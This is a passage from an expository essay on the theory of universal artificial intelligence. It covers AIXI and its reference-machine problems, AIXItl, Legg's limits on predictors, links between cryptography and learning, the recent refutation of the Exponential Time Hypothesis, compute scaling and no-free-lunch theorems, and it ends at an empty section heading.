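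Every pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.5, as all three programs predict, so the weights never change. AIXI could keep pulling the left lever forever. If the right lever gives a reward of 1, AIXI gets only half the possible reward, even though it correctly predicts everything it sees.

#### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen with almost any behaviour. For any computable policy, meaning any rule for acting that a program can follow, and any small number ε, they construct a "dogmatic prior". It gives most of the weight to an environment that acts normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, the first time it departs. The remaining weight goes to the ordinary mixture of environments, and is so small that leaving the policy is always worth less than ε. AIXI therefore follows the policy as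 long as it expects more than ε from doing so. The prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

One of their examples is a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3. This is above a small ε, so an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior copies the policy and does worse than random guessing. The trap works only if AIXI takes future rewards into account. If it plans only one step ahead, the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well.

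Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. Leike and Hutter alter the reference machine so that every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the agent's two actions are swapped at that step. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference. AIXI therefore assigns all policies the same value, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

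The same constructions show that the Legg–Hutter score depends heavily on the choice of machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on another. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

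#### Looking for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the order of agents. They proposed limiting the machine's complexity, for example by allowing it only a few internal states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on highly intelligent agents, and found that it did not much change the order of their own simple agents. The worked example fits this expectation, since the generalist's score did not change. The choice of machine would not affect an agent that did equally well in every environment, but no agent can do that because some environments reward exactly what others punish.

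A related idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. This would rule out the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because one of the interpreters has to be about m bits long. It would do much less to rule out dogmatic priors. With ε at one in a thousand, the dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with 10 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the policy, and a policy such as doing nothing takes very few bits to describe. As Leike and Hutter point out, the idea also presupposes a standard machine, which is what the search was meant to find. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rate all universal machines by how briefly each can imitate the rest, but the calculation has no stable solution.

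Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often consider the choice irrelevant, but they accept that it may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This would help with the lever problem, because people would supply evidence that the agent might never have gathered itself. The agent would also no longer rely on the universal prior alone.

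The result for the first of the five claims about smallness is mixed. The formula stays short even when it includes a full description of the reference machine, because some universal machines need only a few rules. But two equally short versions of the definition could rank the same two agents differently.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Mathematicians have proposed several definitions of the best possible agent besides the one with the top score. Leike and Hutter examine these definitions for AIXI and find that most of them fail.

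| Sense of "best" | Does AIXI qualify? |
|---|---|
| Earns the most in the actual environment | Only an agent that knew the environment in advance could be sure to |
| Pareto optimal: no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Yes, but so does every other agent |
| Has the highest Legg–Hutter score | Yes, if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine |
| In the long run acts as well as possible in every computable environment | No agent can |
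| Does so on average over time | No, but an agent with added exploration can |

Leike and Hutter show that every agent, however foolish, is Pareto optimal, a property once seen as a real achievement of AIXI. If two agents act differently after some history, a computable environment can lead up to that point, then give reward 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for anything else. The second agent does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good as the first in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites the property but warns that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here.

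Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent sometimes explores even when it expects this to reduce its reward. With any reference machine, its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because once every action is equally bad, any action is optimal.

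Two guarantees still hold. AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do becomes accurate over time, although the lever example shows that this can be of little use. Also, an agent that plans as AIXI does, but considers only environments where no mistake is permanent, learns to act as well as possible if it looks further and further ahead. Much of ordinary life doesn't meet the conditions for this second guarantee, which are that the agent can always get from any situation to any other and that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

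Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It therefore cannot reason about itself as part of the world or about other agents like itself. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows both kinds of reasoning.

### Objections to weighting by simplicity

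Even with an agreed reference machine, one could question why success in simple environments should count for more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. That may be too strong, since complex environments are so numerous that their combined weight need not be negligible. But each one has a weight below 2^−100, so if the world people live in takes more than 100 bits to specify, an agent could fail completely in it and lose almost none of its score.

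Defenders can answer that some preference for simpler environments is unavoidable. Weights on infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if all but finitely many of the weights are tiny. Only finitely many environments have a K below any given number, so almost all very complex environments must get tiny weights under any scheme. This argument does not justify halving the weight for each extra bit of K specifically, or choosing one reference machine over another.

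Genewein and colleagues consider the related objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in ours. They reply that narrowing the set of worlds would require strong extra assumptions, and that choosing a different reference machine is a milder option. Leike and Hutter's results suggest that this option is less mild than it seems, because the choice of machine can reverse how agents rank.

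#### The view from decision theory

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* treats the Legg–Hutter score as one criterion among several. A Bayesian decision-maker assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and maximises the average result, as the Legg–Hutter formula does with its weights. Other criteria need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best possible result in each state is smallest. Decision theory does not rank these criteria by intelligence.

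In the worked example, both alternatives clearly favour the generalist. Its worst result is 0.8, compared with 0 for the specialist. If the best possible reward in each environment is 1, the generalist's largest shortfall is 0.2, compared with 1 for the specialist. Changing the reference machine does not affect these numbers.

Neither criterion works across all computable environments, however. One environment always gives zero reward, so every agent's worst result is 0 and maximin ranks them all equal. Regret has a similar problem. Some environments give a reward of 1 for entering a particular 50-digit code on the first attempt and nothing otherwise. For any agent, there is some code that it would enter with a probability of at most one in 10^50, so every agent's largest shortfall is practically 1. Using either criterion therefore requires restricting the set of environments.

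The paper's economists would welcome that step, because they think intelligence lies in it. They say an intelligent decision-maker works out a realistic set of possibilities, without assuming more than the evidence supports or ignoring credible information. They admit that this makes "realistic" the vague term instead of "intelligence". The definition is also no longer short, since explaining what is realistic in medicine, polling or warfare would take a long list of cases.

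The economists have another reason to distrust Occam's razor. In machine learning, preferring simple models can be justified as a way to avoid errors on new data, without assuming that the truth is simple. They know of no serious foundation for the stronger claim that simple environments are more probable, and observe that scientists find both simple and complex things, from particles to galaxies.

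#### Simplicity and interpretation

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) questions whether simplicity itself helps with prediction. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, but its success on new cases depends on which cases it covers. For example, "unmarried man" is longer than "bachelor", but both pick out the same people. Bennett proves that in a language with a single term for every possible fact, every rule can be one term long, so length cannot separate good rules from bad ones.

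Bennett instead proposes choosing the weakest rule that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the least. Rewording a rule does not change how much it rules out. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 percent.

Short rules often predict well, and Bennett attributes this to confounding. People picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people because bad injuries cause both the pickups and the deaths. Similarly, engineers design computer languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms, so both tend to give short forms to weak, widely useful rules. A learner that picks short rules then gets weak ones without selecting for weakness.

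Bennett's proofs assume that all tasks expressible in the language are equally likely, while Legg and Hutter assume that tasks with short programs are more likely, so each side can prove its own rule best. The experiments support Bennett, although they cover far fewer tasks than either theory does. If Bennett is right, a preference for short programs works only on a reference machine whose short programs already suit the tasks at hand, and choosing such a machine gives the agent some knowledge of its world.

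## Working out what a computable universal learner costs

A programmer can make a computable version of AIXI by limiting the length of the programs it considers and the time each one gets. The code is still short, but it takes far too long to run.

### Searching through all programs

The simplest example is Leonid Levin's search method, which solves any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. The search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of computing time for each extra bit of length, so a program of l bits gets about one step in every 2^l. If that program would find the answer in t steps on its own, the search finds it in about t × 2^l steps. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives an upper limit of twice that number.

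Suppose some program solves the problem in a million steps, and the computer performs 10^18 steps a second. If the program is 40 bits long, the search takes about two seconds. If it is 100 bits long, or about 12 typed characters, the search can take 80 billion years.

The multiplier 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and computer scientists usually ignore constant multipliers when they compare methods. If answers can be checked quickly, Levin's search is by that standard as fast as the best program for the task, even if nobody knows what that program is.

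#### AIXItl

Hutter used a similar idea to design a computable relative of AIXI, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. This agent, AIXItl, competes with every agent program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per round. AIXItl can't rank these programs by the reward that AIXI would expect from each, because no program can compute that number. Instead, each program has to estimate its own future reward, and AIXItl admits only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate. The procedure is:

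1. Go through all strings of a chosen length, l_P bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each round, run every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that runs out of time gets an estimate of 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. Since no admitted program can overestimate, a higher estimate is a stronger guarantee.

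AIXItl is a short program whose length grows only with the logarithm of its three limits, so raising t from a million steps to a billion adds around ten bits. But each round takes time proportional to t × 2^l. To compete with agents of up to 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, AIXItl needs about 10^301 times as long per round as one of those agents.

Preparation takes even longer. Checking all the candidate proofs takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^l_P, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter expects this one-time step to take longer than any reasonable number of rounds combined.

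The guarantee also has gaps. A program might choose good actions but be unable to justify them with a high estimate, or its proof might be too long to be included in the list. AIXItl can also switch programs between rounds, and a program may do badly when it takes over another's plan, as a chess player struggles to continue somebody else's game.

Even so, AIXItl largely establishes one of the five claims about smallness, that a short program would be generally intelligent if it had unlimited time and memory. If any program matches human intelligence and can justify its actions in the required way, AIXItl would match it too if its limits were set high enough. Raising those limits adds very little to AIXItl's length.

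#### Learning quickly and computing quickly

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses an encryption example to distinguish efficiency in data from efficiency in computation. The RSA system encrypts messages with a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. The rule for decrypting a message using only the public number is short: find the two primes, then use them to decrypt. AIXI learns short rules from little data, so in theory it needs little data to learn to break RSA.

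Carrying out the rule takes so long because finding the primes requires an enormous search. The theory of AIXI measures only how much data an agent needs, not how much computing time, and Hutter regards separating the two as one of the main insights that made an elegant theory possible. AIXItl could in principle find the primes during its preparation, but no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

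### Legg's limits on simple predictors

AIXItl competes only with programs up to a fixed length. Solomonoff induction can learn any computable pattern, but Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can do the same.

In this paper, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and requires only that they always produce a guess.

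Some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million coin flips and continues with 0s forever, although the Kolmogorov complexity of such a sequence is usually about a million bits.

#### A sequence that defeats each predictor

For any predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that it gets wrong every time:

1. Run the predictor before it has seen any bits, and write down the opposite of its guess.
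2. Show the predictor that bit, and write down the opposite of its next guess.
3. Repeat with the longer sequence, forever.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. We can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of its guess. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and continuing this way gives 101010... Almost any other predictor would learn this sequence.

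The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the K of the sequence is at most the K of the predictor plus a small constant. Even if the predictor guesses randomly, the program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

#### Why a powerful predictor has to be long

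Legg's main theorem sets a lower bound on a predictor's K. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a K of up to n bits. It cannot learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a K greater than n. That K exceeds the predictor's own K by at most a constant, c, so the predictor's K must be greater than n − c. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a K of up to a million bits must itself contain at least about a million bits.

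Legg shows that about n bits are also enough by constructing a predictor that stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit by copying it from one of those programs whose output matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs print k + 1 bits, and with enough data the predictor can tell their sequences apart.

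Since h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it down takes slightly more than n bits. Everything else in the predictor is a few lines of code, so h makes up nearly all of its length. No algorithm can compute h for every n, because it would reveal which programs halt. The complexity that the theorem requires can therefore consist of stored information about halting, without elaborate machinery.

#### Predictors that nobody can prove will work

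Legg also shows that very powerful predictors cannot be proved to be that powerful. For any consistent formal system, we can write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence with a K of up to n. The program then prints that predictor and stops. It needs a fixed amount of code plus only about log n bits to specify n.

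The predictor it prints must have a K of about n, by the main theorem. For large n, a short program would then have printed something too complex for any short program to print, the same contradiction that proves K uncomputable. So the proof the program searches for cannot exist. Legg estimates that this limit starts at an n of around 1,000, for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

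The results extend from predictors to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. Very powerful computable agents must therefore also be complex.

### A short program that learns every feasible sequence

The same paper contains a positive result that is easy to overlook. Legg describes one fixed short program that learns every sequence whose nth bit appears within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. After seeing n bits, this predictor works as follows:

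1. Run every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the programs that have printed all n observed bits correctly and at least one bit more.
3. List the remaining programs from shortest to longest, with ties in alphabetical order, and guess the next bit of the first one.

When n is large enough, the program that generates the sequence is on the list and stays there. Programs ahead of it drop out when they disagree with the data. The predictor eventually settles on a correct program and makes no more mistakes.

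This does not contradict the main theorem. The sequence built to defeat this predictor comes from a program that has to run the predictor to produce each new bit. That takes around 4^n steps for the nth bit, so the program is too slow for its sequence to be among those the predictor can learn.

The limit of 2^n steps allows about 10^30 steps by the hundredth bit, so it covers any sequence that people could generate at length. Legg notes that an even faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and he identifies them as the source of the negative results.

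#### The price of each guess

After n bits, the learner runs about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, so its next guess takes about 4^(n+1) steps. Each additional bit quadruples the number of steps.

| Bits seen | Steps for the next guess | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 millionths of a second |
| 30 | 5 × 10^18 | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 5 × 10^24 | 8 weeks |
| 50 | 5 × 10^30 | 160,000 years |
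| 60 | 5 × 10^36 | 170 billion years |

Fifty bits are about six typed characters. The predictor also never runs a program longer than the data it has seen, so it cannot find a 1,000-bit program until it has seen 1,000 bits. At that point, a single guess takes around 10^602 steps.

Legg's theorem therefore rules out a compact core if a general learner must learn every sequence that has a short program, however slow that program is. No small learner can do that, even with unlimited time. If the learner only has to learn sequences that someone could actually generate, a small one exists, provided its running time is unlimited. Neither result shows whether a short program that runs in a feasible amount of time could be a good general learner.

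### Whether a cleverer method could be fast

Legg points out that the bit-flipping argument still works when time is limited, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. For any predictor that runs on real hardware, real hardware can also generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A learner therefore needs some advantage over the process it predicts, and the natural one is extra time.

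The time needed by the methods described so far grows exponentially, because each additional bit of program or data multiplies the work. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Whether an efficient learner could predict everything that efficient processes generate depends on whether secure encryption is possible.

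#### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to undo. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. More precisely, an efficient program can compute f(x) from x, but given only f(x) for a randomly chosen x, any efficient program has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output.

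The definition requires a one-way function to be hard to undo on typical inputs. A function that is hard to undo only in rare cases would be useless for encryption, because an eavesdropper could read almost every message. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass list several basic cryptographic tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do, including secure private-key encryption and digital signatures, in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020).

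#### If one-way functions exist

*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) connected one-way functions to Solomonoff's kind of prediction. A programmer can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which is a fast program with a secret key. An efficient observer who lacks the key cannot tell its outputs from coin flips, even after choosing which inputs to test, and so learns nothing that helps predict its other outputs.

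If the key is 256 bits long and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the K of the resulting sequence is at most about 10,256 bits. Solomonoff induction would make a number of errors roughly proportional to that figure and then predict almost perfectly. Legg's short predictor would also learn the sequence eventually, but an efficient learner would still be getting about half the bits wrong when it ran out of time.

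If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict everything that efficient processes generate. This limit applies to large and small learners alike, because a longer program would help only if it already contained the right cryptographic keys. It therefore counts against universal learning, but not against a compact core in particular. People can't predict encrypted messages either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

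#### If one-way functions do not exist

In the other direction, Impagliazzo and Levin state that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program could almost always estimate the probability of the next value in an unknown sequence, provided the sequence comes from a process with a known polynomial time limit. They conclude that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

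Predicting a process is easy for anyone who can run it backwards. Suppose a weather simulator tosses hidden coins and prints a forecast for each day. Someone who has seen a week of forecasts could pick at random among all the coin tosses that would have produced them, then run the simulator forward to get a realistic eighth day. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as the ability to produce hidden coin tosses that fit the output and look almost exactly like the real ones. It restates the 1990 theorem as an equivalence: such extrapolation is possible for infinitely many input lengths if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

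These results are about the average case, so the learner can fail on some very unlikely outputs. Impagliazzo and Levin show that the average time to predict is polynomially related to the average time to invert the hardest one-way function, so either both tasks are feasible or neither is.

Their paper did not spell out the prediction algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked it out for a broad class of processes. Each process starts from a hidden state of s bits, which another efficient process picks at random. At every stage, an efficient program produces a sample and updates the state. The learner, which does not know either process, sees the samples up to a randomly chosen stage and must imitate the next one.

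By the theorem, an efficient randomised learner can do this for every such process if and only if no one-way functions exist, including functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily all. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's distribution for the next sample is within ε of the true one. It needs a number of samples proportional to s/(ε²δ). For a hidden state of s = 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million samples times some constant.

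*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives the same formula for Solomonoff induction with unlimited time, where s is the length of the program that generates the data. In a world without one-way functions, an efficient learner would therefore need the same amount of data as the ideal one, up to a constant factor.

"Pessiland" is one of five possible worlds that Impagliazzo described in 1995, and nobody has ruled out that it is ours. In Pessiland, many search problems are hard even in typical cases, yet one-way functions do not exist, so people have neither fast algorithms for those problems nor encryption. Hirahara and Nanashima observe that it would be a wonderful place for machine learning, and suggest renaming it "Learnabilica".

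Their learning algorithms also have a guarantee for individual data sets that depends on computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the data when the description has to run quickly. The learner's running time grows exponentially with depth. An efficient process is very unlikely to produce data with much depth, so the learner is fast on almost everything such a process produces.

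An efficient universal learner of this kind might also be short. Levin's search could invert the function, because a proposed inverse can be checked by running the function forwards. If an efficient program for inverting the function exists, the search is also efficient in the technical sense, but it could still be useless in practice because its running time is still multiplied by 2^l.

#### The difficulty of finding short programs

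Liu and Pass connect one-way functions directly to a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity. This version, written K^t, is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, where t depends on the string's length. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because an algorithm can run every candidate program for t steps. This search takes exponential time, and the question is whether a much faster method exists.

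Their theorem applies to any polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than the string's length n, such as n². One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard" on average, meaning that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised program gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. If p(n) were n², for example, every efficient program would fail on at least one in a million 1,000-bit strings.

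The average is over all strings of length n, each equally likely. Almost all of them are nearly incompressible, so a program that always answered "about n" would rarely be off by more than a few bits. The theorem is about computing the exact value. It does not show that finding a short program for a photograph or a page of text is hard, because such data are a tiny fraction of all strings.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to draw samples from a time-limited universal prior instead of calculating its probabilities. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that calculating them is, roughly speaking, feasible only if one-way functions do not exist, and its method needs only approximate samples. Drawing a sample is much easier, because a computer can run a randomly chosen program for a limited time and use whatever it prints. Sampling programs that fit a given set of data is harder, and Hirahara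 and Nanashima needed one-way functions not to exist for that step. If one-way functions do exist, no sampling method can predict pseudorandom sequences either, so this approach has to aim for less than universal prediction.

### Which hardness arguments still stand

Arguments that a fast general learner is impossible often assume that certain problems have no fast solution, and one of the best-known of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

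The most famous question about such problems, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The example problem is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast solutions or none do. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon.

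If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist, because undoing a function is a problem whose answers are easy to check. Efficient universal prediction would then be possible. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some cases are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to undo in typical cases.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

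The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes a more specific claim about one of these problems, 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better, in the sense that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0.

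OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The proof gives an algorithm that runs in time 2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n)) times a polynomial, where c is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

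The practical gain is tiny. With a million variables, and ignoring the constant, the new exponent is only about 3 percent smaller than n. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method people normally use for such problems.

The refutation also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis. Researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, including finding large groups of mutual friends. Fortnow points out that those conclusions might still be true but have lost their support. The algorithm gives no new results for some other well-known problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

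| Claim | What it assumes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor for all sequences with a K of up to n needs about n bits | Nothing unproved | Proved |
| No efficient learner predicts everything that efficient processes generate | One-way functions exist | Assumption unproved, and unaffected by the refutation |
| Some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution | P differs from NP | Open |
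| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost its support |

The new 3-SAT algorithm does not rule out one-way functions, because it is still far slower than polynomial time and their definition only requires that no polynomial-time program can invert them. However, the argument that a general learner needs exponential time because fitting programs to data is at least as hard as 3-SAT no longer works. The weaker claim that such a learner cannot run in polynomial time would still hold if P differs from NP.

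These results do not establish how hard useful problems are in practice. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and that within five years AI models were finding the proofs themselves. Apart from breaking codes, he now struggles to name a real-world use for P = NP that people cannot achieve in other ways. This is one expert's impression, but it suggests that a learner can be very useful without coming close to universal prediction. Whether real environments are easier than the worst case is a separate question that depends on what a learner already knows about them.

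### Improvement with more computing power

An imperfect universal learner could still be useful, so one could hope for approximations that improve steadily as computers do. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as its limits on program length, time and proof length increase. Genewein and colleagues treat the theory around AIXI, which they call Universal AI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. They place human-level AI on this continuum and consider how growth in computing could carry machines past that level.

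Genewein and colleagues measure effective compute, which combines three trends. Each year, the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If this continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion.

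Even if computing power grew tenfold every year, a method that tries every program would gain very little. Each extra bit of program length doubles AIXItl's work per round, so in the same time it could handle programs only about 3.3 bits longer each year. After a decade, that would add up to 33 bits, or about four typed characters. Legg's short predictor could then make its guess after 50 bits in about eight minutes instead of 160,000 years, but its guess after 67 bits would still take more than 160,000 years.

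The rapid progress of recent AI must therefore come from methods that find useful programs without trying them all, such as training neural networks. The theorems about AIXItl do not apply to these methods, so they cannot show that trained systems will keep getting closer to AIXI as computing power grows. That part of the case for steady improvement depends on observed trends.

Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can be sure how capability will respond to more computing. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a tenfold yearly increase in computing gives only one step a year. If capability is instead proportional to computing, it also grows tenfold each year. Exhaustive search is an extreme case of the first pattern. The performance of trained models has been highly predictable from the amount of computing over limited ranges, though the relationship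 has sometimes broken down. Genewein and colleagues also say that the current approach might reach its limits by the end of the decade.

Past progress in algorithms gives some evidence about whether one insight could make a learner feasible. According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency has come from many small, accumulated changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. This covers about a decade of progress within the current approach, and a different kind of learner could improve in a different way.

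## Checking how much an agent must know about its environments

A short learner can do well at many tasks only if the tasks share some structure that it can use, as the rule for Nim uses binary numbers. Without shared structure, no learner does better on average than any other. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist.

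### When every rule does equally well

Suppose a function labels each of three inputs, A, B and C, as 0 or 1. There are eight such functions. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. The table shows how well three simple rules predict C's label across all eight functions.

| Labels of A and B | Label of C | Copy B's label | Reverse B's label | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
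| 0, 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1, 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Every rule for guessing C's label from the labels of A and B is right for four of the eight functions. Exactly two functions fit any given labels of A and B, one for each label of C, so any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other.

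*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a more general version of this result. If all functions from inputs to labels are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average error on inputs it has not seen, regardless of the amount of training data. The error is 50 percent with two possible labels and 90 percent with ten. Under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

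### Breaking the tie with a universal prior

The tie can break when the functions have unequal weights. Suppose the two constant functions, 000 and 111, have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. Copying B's label is then right with probability 2/3, and reversing it with probability 1/3. Some unequal weightings keep the tie. If 000 and 001 had the extra weight instead, every rule would still be right half the time, because those two functions differ only in C's label.

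The universal prior favours constant functions because they have short programs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under this prior, some algorithm has an average error below 50 percent when there are two labels, enough inputs, and a fixed number of inputs left to predict. The whole advantage in their proof comes from one function, which labels every input 1, and they call the result "extremely weak".

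They get a more useful result for a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the true labelling has a complexity of K bits, and the learner sees labels for a small fraction θ of n inputs, its error rate is at most about 2K/(θn). With a million inputs, 10 percent of them labelled, and a K of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2 percent. This learner is uncomputable, so any practical version would be an approximation.

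Even a learner with an ideal preference for simplicity also needs suitably broad training data. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of 16 four-bit inputs, each labelled with its own first bit. If the learner is trained on only the eight inputs that start with 0, the simplest consistent rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the training inputs by tossing a coin usually avoids this problem.

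### Simple problems that are hard to search

Many tasks involve testing options one at a time to find the best one, such as the mix of chemicals that cures the most patients. If all functions from options to results are equally likely, a search that moves towards better results takes as long on average to find the best option as one that moves towards worse results.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove that the universal prior breaks this tie too, once there are enough options. But they also prove that the gain is limited, because for any computable search the average number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of options. Their argument resembles Legg's construction of a sequence that a given predictor fails to predict. A short program can simulate the search and construct a function whose best option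 the search tests last. The complexity of this function is at most the length of the search program plus a constant, so its weight under the prior stays above a fixed level however many options there are.

That level can be extremely low, around 2^−100 for a search program of 100 bits, so the theorem allows large differences between searches in practice.

A more concrete obstacle is a function that is 0 everywhere except at one option, where it is 1. Specifying that option among a million takes only about 20 bits, so the function is simple. But a failed test rules out only the option tested, and if every position is equally likely, any search needs about 500,000 tests on average. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not capture how hard a search is.

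A general agent has to search as well as predict, so a world with short laws would not be enough to make a short learner capable. The world also has to contain clues that lead towards good options. Encryption causes a similar problem for prediction.

### Structure in real data

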